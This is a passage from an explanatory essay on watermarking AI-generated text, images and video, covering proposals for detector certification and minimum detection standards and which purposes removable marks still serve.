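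The estimate also covers only marked content. If 20% of essays were marked, and a third of the AI-written essays came from models that don't mark text, then 30% of all essays would be AI-written. A fall in the marked share from one year to the next could mean that students were using AI less, editing its output more, or switching models. An outside researcher would need a representative sample, which usually requires the platform's cooperation.

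A university could reduce these problems by asking volunteers to write essays with and without AI, letting them edit as usual, and measuring t and f on the results. Susser and colleagues add that people have less reason to remove marks if nobody will punish them individually. This should hold for students in an anonymous survey, but it may not for musicians if a streaming service cuts payments to genres with a lot of AI music.

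### What can regulators hold a developer to?

Since no developer can promise a watermark that survives every attack, Delbianco and colleagues propose holding developers to specific claims that others can test. In their view, a duty to mark outputs does not include a guarantee that the mark will be detectable.

Before launch, the developer would issue a certificate for one version of its model and detector. The certificate would list the languages, text lengths and kinds of editing covered, with error rates for each, and the cases in which the detector had failed. Each time someone checked a text, the detector would return a signed report that identified the exact text and detector version and stated whether the text fell within the certified range. The report could never give the probability that an AI wrote the text. After launch, the developer would keep monitoring the error rates and recalibrate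 the detector whenever the model changed.

Their simulation of a simplified watermark shows why the certificate needs this much detail. With 10% of tokens replaced, the detector confirmed the mark in 24% of marked texts of 200 tokens, but in 90% of those with 3,200 tokens. Entropy, or how much choice of words a text allows, mattered just as much. In two sets of texts with the same length and the same amount of editing, the detector gave an inconclusive answer for 5% of the higher-entropy texts and 52% of the lower-entropy ones.

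The worst errors came from calibrating the detector only on unedited texts. It was set to rule out no more than 10% of marked texts, but when 15% of the tokens were replaced, it wrongly ruled out between 80% and nearly 100% of them. A developer that calibrated its detector this way would tell teachers and editors that edited text from its own model didn't carry its mark.

With such certificates, a regulator could repeat the tests and penalise a developer whose detector did worse than promised. A student accused of cheating could show that the essay was outside the certified range, and neither the student nor the regulator would have to prove that the watermark should have survived everything.

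But under this proposal, a developer could write an honest certificate that covers very little, such as only unedited English essays of more than 3,000 tokens. Delbianco and colleagues see a related problem in the EU's Code of Practice, which lets companies restrict access to an unreliable text detector, so a company that would rather not open its detector has less reason to improve it.

### Marking without agreed standards

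Nemecek and colleagues argue that marking without standards risks becoming symbolic compliance, in which a company satisfies the wording of a rule without serving its purpose. Laws require "robust" marks but do not specify how much damage a mark must survive. A company can therefore announce a watermark, improve its reputation and claim to comply, even if the watermark fails after one paraphrase. A stronger watermark would cost more and might drive away customers.

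They first made this argument in May 2025, when most marking was voluntary. Companies now risk fines under the EU's rules as well as damage to their reputations. But the main criticism still applies, because companies may use their own tests until common benchmarks exist.

They propose a minimum standard for detectors. In important settings such as elections and education, a detector would have to find at least 90% of marked items after a standard set of changes, with a false positive rate of no more than 1%. For the most critical uses, the figures would be 95% and 0.1%. Accredited laboratories would run the tests, and regulators could fine companies or bar systems that failed. The standard would cover routine editing and attackers with limited resources, but not the unlimited attacker to whom the impossibility result applies.

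Similar arrangements already exist. In the United States, private laboratories test encryption products against a federal standard, and the manufacturer pays. But a fixed test isn't enough by itself. Nemecek and colleagues note that Volkswagen's diesel cars passed the official laboratory test for years before independent researchers measured their emissions on the road.

To limit the burden on small developers, everyone would submit their watermarks to publicly funded benchmarks at little cost. Whoever used a system in an important setting would pay for the full audit, so a developer that only published an open model would not have to. Nemecek and colleagues think the benchmarks could be ready within a year, because researchers have already built most of the tests. Enforcement and international recognition would take two to four years.

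The picture and video watermarks would pass the 90% standard for the changes their developers tested. SynthID-Text would fail even before editing, at 86.6%. If regulators applied the standard to text now, they would have to either keep chatbots out of schools or accept that schools can't rely on the watermark. The second seems more sensible, and it would be useful for a test to show that. A common minimum would also stop developers from writing certificates that cover almost nothing, so the two proposals work better together.

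Standards would reduce false confidence less than Nemecek and colleagues suggest. They blame it on symbolic, unaudited marking and want companies to publish how their marks fail. But someone scrolling through a feed won't read that documentation, and many AI pictures would still have no label because they come from models that don't mark their output.

### Which purposes survive the objections?

Even a removable mark can be used to trace widely shared pictures and video, if they came from a major company's tools and somebody checks for the mark. Fact-checkers already do this, and it doesn't require every model to mark its output.

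Removable watermarks are also useful for **keeping AI output out of training data**. A developer can search for its own watermark without anyone else's help, and few people have a reason to hide text from that search. The search will miss text that people have heavily edited.

Even if marks can be removed, researchers can still use them to measure how much AI content a large collection contains, provided they calibrate the detector on realistically edited examples and report the result as a count of marked content. These measurements are more reliable for trends than for exact levels, as long as people's editing habits and choice of models stay much the same.

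Marks that can be removed can still slow down spam somewhat. They can make spamming with popular image and video tools harder, and platforms can combine evidence across posts. They do little against an operation that runs an open model.

A text watermark alone cannot prove that a particular person misused AI, and a positive result is at most a reason to ask questions.

Removable marks cannot stop fraudsters and state campaigns, or certify unmarked content as human-made. Either goal would require marks on nearly all AI output, including output from models whose users have good reason to leave them off.
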